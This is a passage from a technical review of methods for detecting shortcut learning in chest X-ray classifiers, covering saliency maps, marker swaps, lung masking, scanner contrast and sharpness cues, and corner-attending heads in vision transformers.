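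To test whether the highlighted pixels mattered, the team took 100 films that the network had classified as negative and replaced the top 10% of pixels with those from an average positive film. This changed the output significantly more than replacing the same number of random pixels. The highlighted pixels therefore influenced the output, but the network could have been responding to a marker, an unusual brightness or the absence of a shoulder in a highlighted corner.

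### Generated pairs

The next method, CycleGAN, shows what would have to change for a film to look as if it came from the other class. One network learns to convert negative films into films that resemble the positive collection, and another learns the reverse. Two more networks are trained to distinguish the generated films from real ones, which pushes the first two to produce convincing films. Training also penalises any difference between the original film and the result of converting it to the other class and back. This keeps each generated film close to its original, so a person can compare the two side by side.

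The generated "positive" films had whiter lungs on both sides, a real sign of COVID-19. Their laterality markers, annotations and border brightness also differed. The detectors usually assigned the generated films to the new class.

This confirms that the detectors used something that CycleGAN had changed. But CycleGAN changed the lungs, markers and borders together, so the result can't show which of these the detectors used. The image pairs let a reader see how the two collections differ, but a detector might use all of those differences or only one.

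### Exchanging the markers

DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited films by hand, one cue at a time. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative film and recorded the change in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability of COVID-19. They also moved the shoulders in another negative film to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the positive collection.

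| Film | Edit | Log odds | Probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Marker from the negative film | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% |
| Negative | Marker from the positive film | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → 50% |
| Another negative | Shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.001% → 0.8% |

The last column is converted from the published log odds. Changing the marker raised the negative film's predicted chance of COVID-19 from one in a million to even odds, although the lungs had not changed. The positive film remained clearly positive, so the network did not rely on the marker alone.

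Pasting anything into a film might change the network's score, so the team repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's score more than it did. This control is useful, but most random patches contain nothing as bright and sharp as a metal letter, so a marker from another patient in the same collection would have been a stricter comparison.

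The marker exchange is the most direct evidence in the study because it changed only the marker in each film. It shows that the network used the marker on these films, but not how much of the AUC of 0.992 came from markers. Measuring that would require making the same edit across a whole test set. Dhont and colleagues' networks scored just as well on COVIDxB8 with the markers blacked out, so a detector that uses markers may not need them.

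### Can a map reveal an unknown shortcut?

DeGrave and colleagues could interpret a highlighted marker because Zech and colleagues had already raised suspicions about markers. Saliency maps are less helpful when nobody knows what to look for. For example, Sadre and colleagues' maps of whole films gave little hint that networks could do almost as well without the lungs.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found little support for their starting assumption that a network whose maps highlight the right area will work better at a new hospital. They used pneumonia films from the RSNA contest, on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the affected areas. In training, 90% of the films with pneumonia came from one view (AP or PA), and in testing most came from the other. An ordinary ResNet-18 had an AUC of 0.20,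 far below chance, compared with 0.76 when view and pneumonia were unrelated.

The team then tried several ways of making the network ignore everything outside the radiologists' boxes. For each, they measured how closely the most salient pixels overlapped with the boxes, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training method | AUC | Overlap of map and boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 |
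| Shuffle the pixels outside the boxes | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalise differences between internal responses to whole and shuffled films (ActDiff) | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Train a second network to spot those differences, and the first to hide them | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Penalise gradients outside the boxes (GradMask) | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalise gradients outside the boxes, another formula (RRR) | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The network with the best saliency maps performed no better than guessing. Maps from the network with the highest AUC were slightly worse than the ordinary network's. An auditor who chose between the networks by their maps would have picked the wrong one.

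Viviano and colleagues did find a strong relationship in an artificial dataset, where the confounder was a small box in the corner of the image. The results probably differ because X-ray view affects the whole film, including the lungs, so a network can detect it from inside the radiologists' boxes. The researchers caution that their datasets were small and that the shifts between training and testing were extreme.

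A second problem is false alarms. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. They trained other networks on images with stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images from other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the class that had the cue in training. They classed a network as reliant if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue.

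The researchers knew which networks relied on the tag, so they could test the maps. On tagged images, the maps of reliant networks highlighted the tag, but the maps of normal networks could also wrongly suggest reliance on it. On images without the tag, which might be all an unsuspecting auditor has, the maps of reliant and normal networks differed too little to reveal the problem. The methods worked less well for background blur, which has no obvious edges to highlight.

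Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw saliency maps, some other kinds of explanation, and some only the predictions. The only explanation that helped people detect the shortcut was a method that measures the influence of a concept chosen in advance, and it helped only when the cue was visible and people had been told about possible cues.

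*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective. Because of the false alarms, a highlighted marker is still only a reason to try exchanging it, not proof that the network uses it.

### Hiding the lungs from a network and a doctor

Another approach requires knowing only where the disease should be visible, so auditors don't have to guess which cue the model uses. For *Mask of truth*, Sourget and colleagues made five versions of 93,203 PadChest films: the whole film, two with the lungs removed, and two with only the lungs. In each pair, one version was masked along the lung outlines and the other with rectangles. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version and tested them on all five.

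Networks trained and tested without the lungs did well, as in earlier studies. Even with rectangles covering the lungs, the AUC for pneumonia was 0.74. A new experiment tested networks trained on whole films, without retraining them. For all five findings, these networks did better on films without the lungs than on films showing only the lungs. On the lung-only films, they scored close to chance or below it for pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and partial lung collapse.

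Some of the poor performance on lungs alone may come from the black background, because a film showing only the lungs is mostly black and unlike anything in the training data. The network's internal response to a whole film was closer to its response to the same film without lungs (cosine similarity 0.90, where 1 is identical in direction) than to its response to the lungs alone (0.76). Keeping a rectangle around the lungs instead of a tight outline raised the second figure to 0.89 and improved performance considerably. But the rectangle also brings back the heart and the edges of the lungs, where some signs of disease appear.

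To check whether the films without lungs still contained legitimate signs of disease, the team showed 75 films, masked and unmasked, to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The resident identified two of the 35 instances of the five findings in the films without lungs. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are hidden. This suggests that the networks were using information that doctors don't use, but the evidence comes from one reader, who also found some of the unmasked films difficult without knowing the view.

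Sourget and colleagues also made maps with SHAP, which covers up parts of an image and measures how the output changes. For an enlarged heart, the maps highlighted both the heart and pacemakers. On films without lungs, they highlighted areas near the edge for no apparent reason. The researchers note that such maps may miss cues like scanner noise, which has no particular location.

An experiment on eye photographs shows that a saliency map can highlight the right region even when the network relies on a misleading feature within it. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the size of the cup, a hollow in the optic disc, relative to the disc itself. The SHAP maps correctly highlighted the disc. But when the researchers took networks trained on the disc alone and slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma images, the AUC rose to 1.0. Those networks were evidently responding to the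 size of the visible disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma on its own.

### Comparing what three networks look at

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inspection of individual maps with a statistical test called OSCAR. The test requires three networks: the one being audited, one trained to recognise the suspected confounder, and a baseline trained to find the disease in data where disease and confounder are unrelated. In the chest X-ray experiment, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the confounder was the patient's sex.

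The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map for every test image with each network.
2. Divide the maps into the same regions, such as a grid, and rank the regions in each map by their average saliency.
3. Take each region's median rank across all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Measure how closely the ranking of the network under test matches that of the sex classifier, after removing what the baseline's ranking can explain.

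The last step is necessary because any two chest X-ray networks might favour the middle of the film. Achara and colleagues fit a straight line to predict each of the other two rankings from the baseline's. They then calculate the correlation between the prediction errors, called a partial correlation.

The network under test was trained on 10,000 CheXpert films. In all but 50 of them, the women had fluid around the lungs and the men did not. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network design and how the image was divided. It fell towards zero as more exceptions were added.

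A simpler check would not have detected this change. Achara and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict sex from the numbers that a ResNet-50 computes just before its final output. The classifier performed about equally well on the skewed network (AUC 0.92) and the balanced one (0.91), even though the skewed network had much lower accuracy on its worst group of patients. OSCAR is therefore better than this check at detecting when a network uses a cue, though the researchers call its evidence correlational.

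OSCAR also produces a map of the regions that contribute most to the correlation. Reducing the influence of these regions in a network that classified photographs of faces raised its worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for a ResNet-50 and fell slightly for an InceptionV3. Signs of a patient's sex are probably spread over much of the chest, so reducing the influence of a few regions may not remove them.

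In principle, the method could test for a hospital cue instead of sex, but the baseline requires both sick and healthy patients from every hospital. The standard COVID-19 datasets lacked these because their positive and negative films came from different places.

### Adding a disease to a healthy chest

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) edits the X-ray, as DeGrave and colleagues did, but uses an image generator to add a disease. It cites studies in which saliency maps barely changed after researchers randomised the network's weights, which suggests that the maps may reflect edges in the image more than the network's reasoning.

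RoentMod combines RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from text, with an existing method for modifying images, and needed no further training. It adds noise to a real X-ray and then removes the noise step by step, guided by a prompt such as "left upper lobe mass". A strength setting controls how much of the original it can change.

A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited films. They judged 93% realistic, although they saw no real films for comparison. The requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of films for six conditions: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (oedema), fluid around them (effusion), pneumonia, hernia and a lung mass. It appeared less often for emphysema and lung nodules, so the team dropped those two.

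They then edited films with no recorded abnormality, adding one condition at a time, and checked the scores for the other five. They tested two DenseNet-121 networks and two larger models, ElixrB and Ark+, both trained on several collections. To make the scores comparable, they converted each score to a percentile of the same model's scores across the whole collection.

In all four models, adding one condition changed the scores for others. ElixrB's scores changed most, especially those for pneumonia and oedema, which rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+'s scores changed least overall, but adding a lung mass raised its scores for every other condition by 20 to 58 points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models treat signs of one disease as evidence for others.

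The edits are too imprecise to settle this. RoentMod often enlarged the heart when the requested edit did not include it, in 92% of films with added oedema and 35% to 50% of those with other added conditions. A higher score for an enlarged heart on the oedema films is therefore mostly correct. Unrequested enlargement is less likely to explain higher enlarged-heart scores on the other films, because the team reported the median change and at most half of the films for each condition had an enlarged heart.

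The editing experiment also lacks a control like the random patches in the marker experiment. The team compared edited films with untouched originals, not with films that had gone through the generator without gaining a disease, so any trace left by the generator could affect the scores. Both larger models tended to report oedema on edited films whatever condition had been added, which could be a shortcut or an effect of the editing. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may include changes too subtle for a human reader to see.

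They also trained a new DenseNet-121 on 65,315 NIH films and 136,000 synthetic ones made with RoentMod. The table compares it with the existing DenseNet-121, which was trained on NIH films alone.

| Condition | NIH: existing | NIH: with RoentMod | PadChest: existing | PadChest: with RoentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Oedema | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
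| Effusion | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Hernia | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Lung mass | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The AUC rose by between 0.03 and 0.19 on NIH films. At the Spanish hospital, it rose by between 0.01 and 0.11 for five conditions and fell slightly for lung masses. The new network also reacted much less to added conditions, but it tended to miss one disease when another was present, because each synthetic film was made to show a single disease.

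It is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing shortcuts. Different teams trained the two networks on different selections of NIH patients, so the synthetic films were not the only difference between them. The generator had learned from MIMIC-CXR, so its films could also have given the network information about how diseases look at another hospital.

RoentMod tests whether a model confuses diseases that occur together. Adding a mass to a lung doesn't change the hospital marker, so a model could pass the test while still relying on that marker to recognise the hospital.

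### What an auditor has to know first

| Method | What the auditor needs | Does it establish use? |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | No named cue, but an idea of what to look for | No, and it can raise false alarms |
| Generated pairs (CycleGAN) | Films from both classes | Only that the network uses something among the changes |
| Marker exchange | A suspected cue that can be cut out | Yes, for the films edited |
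| Masking with a reader | Where the disease should appear, and a doctor | Only that cues outside that area affect the output |
| OSCAR | A suspected cue, labels for it and balanced data | No, but it gives correlational evidence |
| RoentMod | A disease that the generator can add convincingly | Partly, if the edit changes nothing else |

The methods that require the least prior knowledge also give the least specific results. An auditor can combine methods, as DeGrave and colleagues did, by using saliency maps and generated image pairs to find possible confounders and then editing them one at a time. Editing works well for a laterality marker, which has clear edges and can be pasted into another film. A scanner signature affects every pixel, including those that show the disease, so an auditor can't cut it out and must alter the contrast, sharpness or noise of the whole film.

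## Contrast and sharpness as cues that five architectures learned, 2023

### Where a scanner signature comes from

The grey values in a radiograph depend on the machine and its software as well as on the patient. Lower exposure makes the image noisier because X-rays reach the detector at random. The relative noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of X-rays, so cutting the dose to a quarter doubles it. Portable machines have less powerful generators and usually produce noisier films, according to *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications*.

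The detector then turns radiation into numbers, on a scale that varies between manufacturers. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 to 2 units of radiation raises the number as much as going from 10 to 20. On a linear scale, the second step raises it ten times as much as the first, so the contrast in the dark and light areas of the same chest differs depending on the scale.

Next, the manufacturer's software adjusts the contrast, sharpens edges and suppresses noise. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* notes that in mammography each manufacturer has its own software, often with several versions in use at once, and that settings change over time. X-ray departments rarely alter the default settings, according to *Contemporary research in digital radiography*. But *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality* used two chest X-ray machines of the same GE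 model at Cambridge University Hospitals, and radiologists had chosen different settings for each. A signature can therefore point to a manufacturer, a single room or a period of time.

Researchers add to the signature when they convert the files. Hospital files can hold thousands of grey levels, but the images that networks train on often have only 256. The conversion spreads a range of stored values, called a window, over those 256 levels. If two tissues are stored as 2,000 and 2,200, a window 4,000 wide puts them about 13 levels apart, and a window 1,000 wide puts them about 51 apart. Shrinking or compressing the file then removes some fine detail.

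*An anthropomorphic phantom representing a prematurely born neonate for digital x-ray imaging* (Irnstorfer, Unger and colleagues, 2019) measured these differences without any variation between patients. The team 3D-printed a plastic model that looks like a premature baby on an X-ray and imaged it on four systems, using the settings each manufacturer recommended for newborns. Contrast and sharpness visibly differed, and the signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 51.7 to 183. Dose alone would have to differ twelvefold to produce that range, but the doses were nearly the same, so most of the variation must come from the equipment and its processing.

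### The same pixels as the disease

Pneumonia appears as a whiter patch with blurred edges, so a network has to find it from local contrast and sharpness. The machine alters both throughout the image, so its signature remains after cropping or masking.

In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) tested how well networks could still identify a film's collection when all the films had the same file format, compression setting and size. They used 100,000 films from each of the four large public collections. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, and guessing would score about 25.

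| What the network saw | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film cropped to the lungs, top corners blacked out | 97.8 | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| Only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels | 95.5 | 99.0 | 91.6 |
| Only line drawings of the organs | 86.3 | 88.6 | 61.3 |

The last row shows that organ outlines also carry information about the source, perhaps because the patients differ or because the outlining software behaves differently on each collection. But all three networks did much better when the images included the tissue itself.

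The signature is also easy to detect in newer models. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) fitted simple linear classifiers to the numbers that 18 public models compute from a radiograph. The classifiers identified the manufacturer, out of 15, for 86% of films, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common one. Many of the models had been trained on everyday photographs or tissue slides rather than X-rays. The models do not necessarily use the manufacturer's signature, even though it can be detected.

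### Training a network to notice one thing

Experiments that compare hospitals can't isolate contrast or sharpness, because hospitals differ in other ways too. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), medical physicists at the University of Wisconsin and Henry Ford Health in Detroit, avoided this problem by building networks that each respond to one of these attributes. They used the networks to inspect datasets before anyone trained a diagnostic model.

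The researchers randomly split 46,894 frontal chest X-rays labeled "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR into two halves of 23,447. They changed the sharpness of every image in one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart, then did the same for contrast. Because the X-rays showed no recorded disease and the split was random, the halves should have had nearly the same mix of ages, machines and markers, leaving the alteration as the only reliable way to separate them.

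The researchers call the resulting networks shortcut detectives. They trained detectives with five architectures, using an ensemble of five networks for each, and tested them in two ways. Both tests used films from Henry Ford Health, where patients with and without COVID-19 had come to the same hospitals in the same months. On the original films, a detective should be unable to separate the two groups (an AUC near 0.5), because if it could, it might be responding to the disease. When the researchers had altered the films of only one group, it should separate the groups almost perfectly.

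| Architecture | Type | Parameters (millions) | Sharpness detective, original films | Contrast detective, original films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 138 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 8 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional | 54 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Swin Transformer | Transformer | 88 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 89 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

In the second test, every model had an AUC of 1.00 when the altered images were the positive ones and 0.00 when they were the negative ones. An AUC of 0.00 is also perfect separation, with the order reversed. The transformer learned the cues as well as the convolutional networks did, and a network with 8 million parameters learned them as well as one with 138 million.

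Every architecture got the maximum score, so the test can't rank them. It also doesn't show which of them would rely on sharpness rather than signs of disease if both were available, because the models had nothing but sharpness to learn.

The first test gave a less clear result than the second. An AUC of 0.56 is close to chance, but with 25,317 films the confidence interval for DenseNet-121 (0.56 to 0.57) excludes 0.5. Either the positive and negative films at Henry Ford differed slightly in sharpness, or the model responded slightly to the disease.

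### What the detectives found

The group then ran the detectives on other COVID-19 collections. The scores below are for the DenseNet-121 versions.

| Collection | Films | Sharpness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 29,986 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin (UW) | 9,799 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Valencia) | 9,219 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (US, many institutions) | 26,525 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

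The sharpness detector was trained only on normal films, yet it separated the COVID-19 films in COVIDx from the negative ones fairly well. A network trained to diagnose COVID-19 on this dataset could come close to a good score by detecting sharpness.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the other three collections are free of these two shortcuts. That is too strong by their own criterion, which counts any AUC significantly different from 0.5 as a sign of a shortcut. Five of the six scores meet it, all except the sharpness score for UW. But the deviations are no bigger than the one they accepted at Henry Ford, so it is reasonable to say that these collections have no large difference in contrast or sharpness.

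The study also compared 1,000 real normal films with 943 synthetic ones from RoentGen, the image generator behind RoentMod. The contrast detective had an AUC of 0.05, meaning its scores separated the two sets almost perfectly but ranked them in reverse. This supports the worry that a model tested on RoentMod's edited films might respond to traces of the generator. However, RoentMod starts from a real film, so the traces in its films may be weaker.

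A detective's AUC can be near 0.5 even when the attribute it was trained on is a usable cue for disease. Suppose half of the positive films came from a very sharp machine, half from a very soft one, and all the negatives from a machine in between. The detective would rank half of the positives above the negatives and half below, for an AUC of 0.5, but a diagnostic network could learn that both extremes mean disease. A collection with an arrow drawn on every positive film could pass both tests, because neither detective was trained to detect arrows. Noise, compression and printed text would each need a separate detective.

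The alterations were also synthetic, and real machines may differ in other ways. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026) compared real soft and sharp versions of the same CT scans with simulated ones. The simulation changed fine texture about one-eighth as much as the real software did, but it changed a network's measurements of nodule size more (by about 1 mm instead of 0.27 mm). If simulated X-ray sharpness is inaccurate in a similar way, an investigator might overlook a real difference.

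Scanner records cannot reliably replace a test on the pixels. In Soliman's scans, four simple measurements of noise and texture identified the processing method with an AUC of about 0.95, but the relevant field in the file header was "STANDARD" for versions the software had processed differently.

### Why the model with the lower score was better

To see how this affected diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues trained one COVID-19 model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford films, a collection of similar size. The table gives the models' AUCs.

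| Trained on | Internal test | UW | BIMCV | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The COVIDx model scored higher than the Henry Ford model on the internal test, but at other hospitals it kept only 14% to 22% of its advantage over chance, while the Henry Ford model kept 89% or more.

A perfect score should have looked suspicious. Some people with COVID-19 have normal chest X-rays. If a share *q* of the infected patients have films that look just like those of uninfected patients, a model that uses only signs of the disease has an AUC of 0.5 on that share and at most 1 on the rest. Its overall AUC can't exceed 0.5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − *q*/2. If 30% of infections are invisible, the limit is 0.85. An AUC of 1.00 therefore requires either a collection in which every infection is visible or a cue other than the disease.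 COVIDx may have had unusually obvious cases, but a model that had learned to recognise those should have done better than 0.57 to 0.61 elsewhere.

The comparison doesn't prove that contrast and sharpness caused the failure. COVIDx also differs from the Henry Ford collection in its patients, labels and markers, and the group did not retrain on COVIDx images with the contrast and sharpness evened out. Image preparation differed too, because the group converted the Henry Ford films and all three external sets from the original hospital files with the default window, but only resized the COVIDx images, which were already in an ordinary image format. Every external test of the COVIDx model therefore also involved a change in image preparation.

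The group's earlier paper, *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (Zhang, Tie and colleagues, 2022), describes the Henry Ford approach in more detail. The group first used a separate network to remove films with no visible abnormality. Their model had an AUC of 0.82 on later Henry Ford films and 0.79 to 0.82 on the same three external collections, although the machines were very different. Carestream had made 53% of the systems behind the training films, while Philips had made 85% of those at UW. The model still worked on films with unfamiliar signatures, presumably because the signature had not predicted the diagnosis in training.

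Training set size mattered much less. Models trained on only 100 Henry Ford patients averaged between 0.70 and 0.73 on the external collections. The COVIDx model, trained on 16,648 patients, did worse at the same institutions, though its test films had not gone through the abnormality filter.

### Changing the machine, or only the image size

A scanner signature can also harm a model without being a confounder. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a VGG16 on 300 films from one Spanish hospital, all taken on the same model of Fujifilm machine. They tested it on films from that hospital and a second one. Half of the films in every set showed COVID-19, so knowing the machine did not help predict the diagnosis.

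| Machine at the second hospital | What changed besides the hospital | Drop in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm, same model | Nothing | 0.098 |
| Carestream | Image processing | 0.189 |
| GE | Image processing, and a linear instead of a logarithmic scale | 0.335 |

The network did no better than chance on the GE films, which is domain shift rather than a shortcut. When the researchers grouped the test films by their activations in the network's last convolutional layer, the groups matched the three makes of machine and did not separate sick from healthy patients. Cropping out the metal markers made no difference.

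The ranking of causes is tentative because each test set had only 94 films and a single GE model represents all linear machines. The team suggests training a separate network for each type of machine. A simpler option may be to train one network on images from several manufacturers. The Henry Ford training set included several, with GE at 19%, and the model worked at hospitals with a different mix.

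In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2023) tested a DenseNet-121 whose training data included images from portable and stationary machines. Most of the portable films came from Canon machines and most of the stationary ones from GE, but the AUC was nearly the same for both (0.68 and 0.69).

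The network's AUC still fell from 0.76 on the original test set to 0.67 on a newer one from the same institution, even though the set of machines was stable. The drop remained when the researchers compared films from the same dates or only unvaccinated patients, and differences in disease severity, age and sex did not fully explain it.

Shenouda and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only how the images were prepared. The original software shrank each film before cropping it to the lungs, and the network then enlarged the crop, which blurred it. When they cropped the original test films at full size instead, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.74, a change within the margin of error. For a version of the network that also used soft-tissue images, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.69. Shrinking the new crops to the old size raised the AUCs to 0.76 and 0.75, respectively.

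## Transformers and image–text models tested for the same cues, 2025–2026

Most of the networks audited up to 2023 were convolutional and trained on films with disease labels. Newer models often differ in design, in the amount of training data, or in learning from reports instead of labels. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that a Swin transformer could learn contrast and sharpness as easily as convolutional networks did, but they trained the networks only for that task. In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for the same cues in transformers, image–text models and large pretrained general-purpose models built by others.

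### Why newer models might have behaved differently

Convolutional networks have small filters that are good at detecting texture, which contains much of a scanner's signature. A transformer can compare distant parts of an X-ray, such as the two lungs, from its first layer. That might help it find disease, but it also makes it easy to connect a diagnosis with a letter in the corner. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) think attention has made the problem worse for this reason.

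The second hope was that pretraining on a larger scale would make models less reliant on these cues. Developers now pretrain a large network once, on images from many sources, and others reuse it as a "foundation model". Users usually leave the network unchanged (frozen) and fit a small classifier to its features, the numbers it computes from each image. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* explains why this should help with tissue slides: the pretraining images come from many laboratories and scanners, so the features should depend less on any one of them.

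Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*: most of these networks learn without labels, by methods designed to capture any difference between images, including technical ones. One such method trains a network to match two altered views of the same image among views of other images. Both views carry the same scanner signature unless the alterations erase it, so recognising the signature helps the network match them.

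*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) points out that films and reports from one source can share regularities. Reports had seemed promising because radiologists write about the patient and rarely about the machine, so a network that learns to match films to reports might concentrate on disease. If a model must match each of 100 films to its report, and half come from each of two hospitals with different writing styles, guessing succeeds 1 time in 100. Recognising only the hospital doubles that to 1 in 50 and lowers the average penalty, −log *p*, from 4.61 to 3.91. Training therefore rewards the model for learning the hospital, even though the task includes no diagnosis to predict.

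### An attention head drawn to the corner

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched inside a transformer for the component that responds to text on a film. Their main network, ViT-Base, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in total. Each head assigns a weight to every patch and passes on the weighted average of the patches' contents. The weights sum to 1, so a head that attended equally to all patches would give each one about 0.5%.

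To find heads with unusually narrow attention, the researchers calculated the entropy of the weights, −Σ *aᵢ* log *aᵢ*, where *aᵢ* is the weight of patch *i*. Entropy is 5.28 when the weights are even and 0 when one patch has all the weight. Three heads in layers 7 to 9 had an entropy below 3. One of them, head 10 in layer 8, put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch in the top left corner of the film, which contained the text "D CLINO". The next most concentrated head in the network put at most 12.4% on any one patch.

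They then ran 200 films from Cohen's COVID-19 collection through the network. For each film, they divided the head's average weight in the top left corner (3 by 3 patches) by its average weight in the middle (6 by 6 patches). They counted a film as affected if this ratio was above 2, which was true of 123 films (62%). The average ratio was 57.5 in the affected films and 0.77 in the others.

The ratio of 57.5 overstates the effect because it depends heavily on how little weight the middle gets. A corner patch in the affected films got 1.64% of the weight on average, about three times an even share. The whole corner got roughly 15% of the head's attention, much less than the 34.6% on one patch of the "D CLINO" film.

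The same head favoured the corner in 79% of 200 NIH films. On the original 200 films, the researchers found similar heads in DeiT-Base (88% of films affected) and ViT-Large (80%).

To test what the head responded to, the researchers first painted the corner a uniform grey. The weight on the middle of the film rose almost eightfold, but the weight on the corner rose too, because the grey square stood out from its surroundings. The paper calls the head both an "annotation-reader" and a "corner-contrast detector", but the second name fits better because the head responded to a square that contained no text.

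Their second test used inpainting, which fills a region with texture copied from around it. Weight on the corner fell in 158 of the 200 films. Weight on the middle rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected films and hardly changed in the others (0.99). This is good evidence that something in the corner, probably text in many cases, was drawing the head's attention. But the researchers did not record which films had text there, and inpainting also removes markers and the edges of the body.

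All of these results come from networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. The head attended to corners before the network had learned anything about chest X-rays, so it can't have developed because text was correlated with disease. Detecting small, high-contrast details helps a network recognise many things in photographs. Such a detector would become part of a shortcut only if a classifier trained on X-rays used its output to predict a diagnosis.

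### Does the diagnosis depend on that head?

Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested this by switching off the head in two transformers that others had fine-tuned on chest X-rays. If the classifier relied on corner text through this head, its predictions should change more often on the affected films.

| Classifier | Heads switched off | Predictions changed, affected films | Predictions changed, other films | *p* |
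|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chest labels | 1 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia | 1 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Five chest labels | 3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

The predictions changed about equally often in both groups. The researchers attribute this to transformers spreading information over many heads, so that a network that loses one or even three can still get the text from the rest. They conclude that the network contains a shortcut that tests of its output can't detect.

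Redundancy could explain the table, but so could a classifier that ignores the text. Switching off three heads doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers chose the two extra heads for their low entropy, and neither put more than about 9% of its attention weight on any patch. The paper does not show that either of these two heads responds to text.

Editing the film would be a better test because it removes the text for every attention head at once. The researchers already had the inpainted films, but they report only how attention changed, not whether the diagnoses did. Tests of a network's output can detect this kind of cue, as DeGrave and colleagues showed by exchanging markers.

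The study also reports that fine-tuning did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers updated only the last two of the model's 12 layers, the share of affected films went from 61.5% to 61.0%. This update could not have made a difference, because attention in layer 8 depends only on the layers up to it, so even the change of one film is hard to explain. When they updated all 12 layers, 121 of the 123 affected films remained affected.

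They suggest that full fine-tuning may even strengthen the shortcut, because the share rose to 62.5%. But that rise is a difference of two films, and the average ratio of corner to middle fell significantly, from 35.6 to 29.2. They also fine-tuned on only 200 images, which is very few for changing a network of this size. They say that the experiment needed is one that compares fine-tuning on films with text and on the same number of films without it.

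The study shows that corner contrast is a readable cue in three transformers, but not that any of them used it for a diagnosis.

Kang and colleagues' method comes closer to testing what the model uses. A transformer can accept any number of patches, so they run the image without each of its 196 patches in turn and record how much the confidence in the correct class falls. They then divide the average influence of the patches outside a box drawn around the object by the average influence of those inside. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model depends more on the surroundings than on the object. Because nothing replaces the deleted patch, the method avoids the problem with the grey square.

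On everyday photographs, transformers with the same design but different training differed substantially in how much they relied on the background, which is a reason not to treat transformers as one group when studying shortcuts. Deleting one patch at a time can miss a cue that covers several patches, because the remaining patches still show it. The method is also unsuited to detecting a scanner signature, which is present in every patch.

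### Six image–text models and the chest drain

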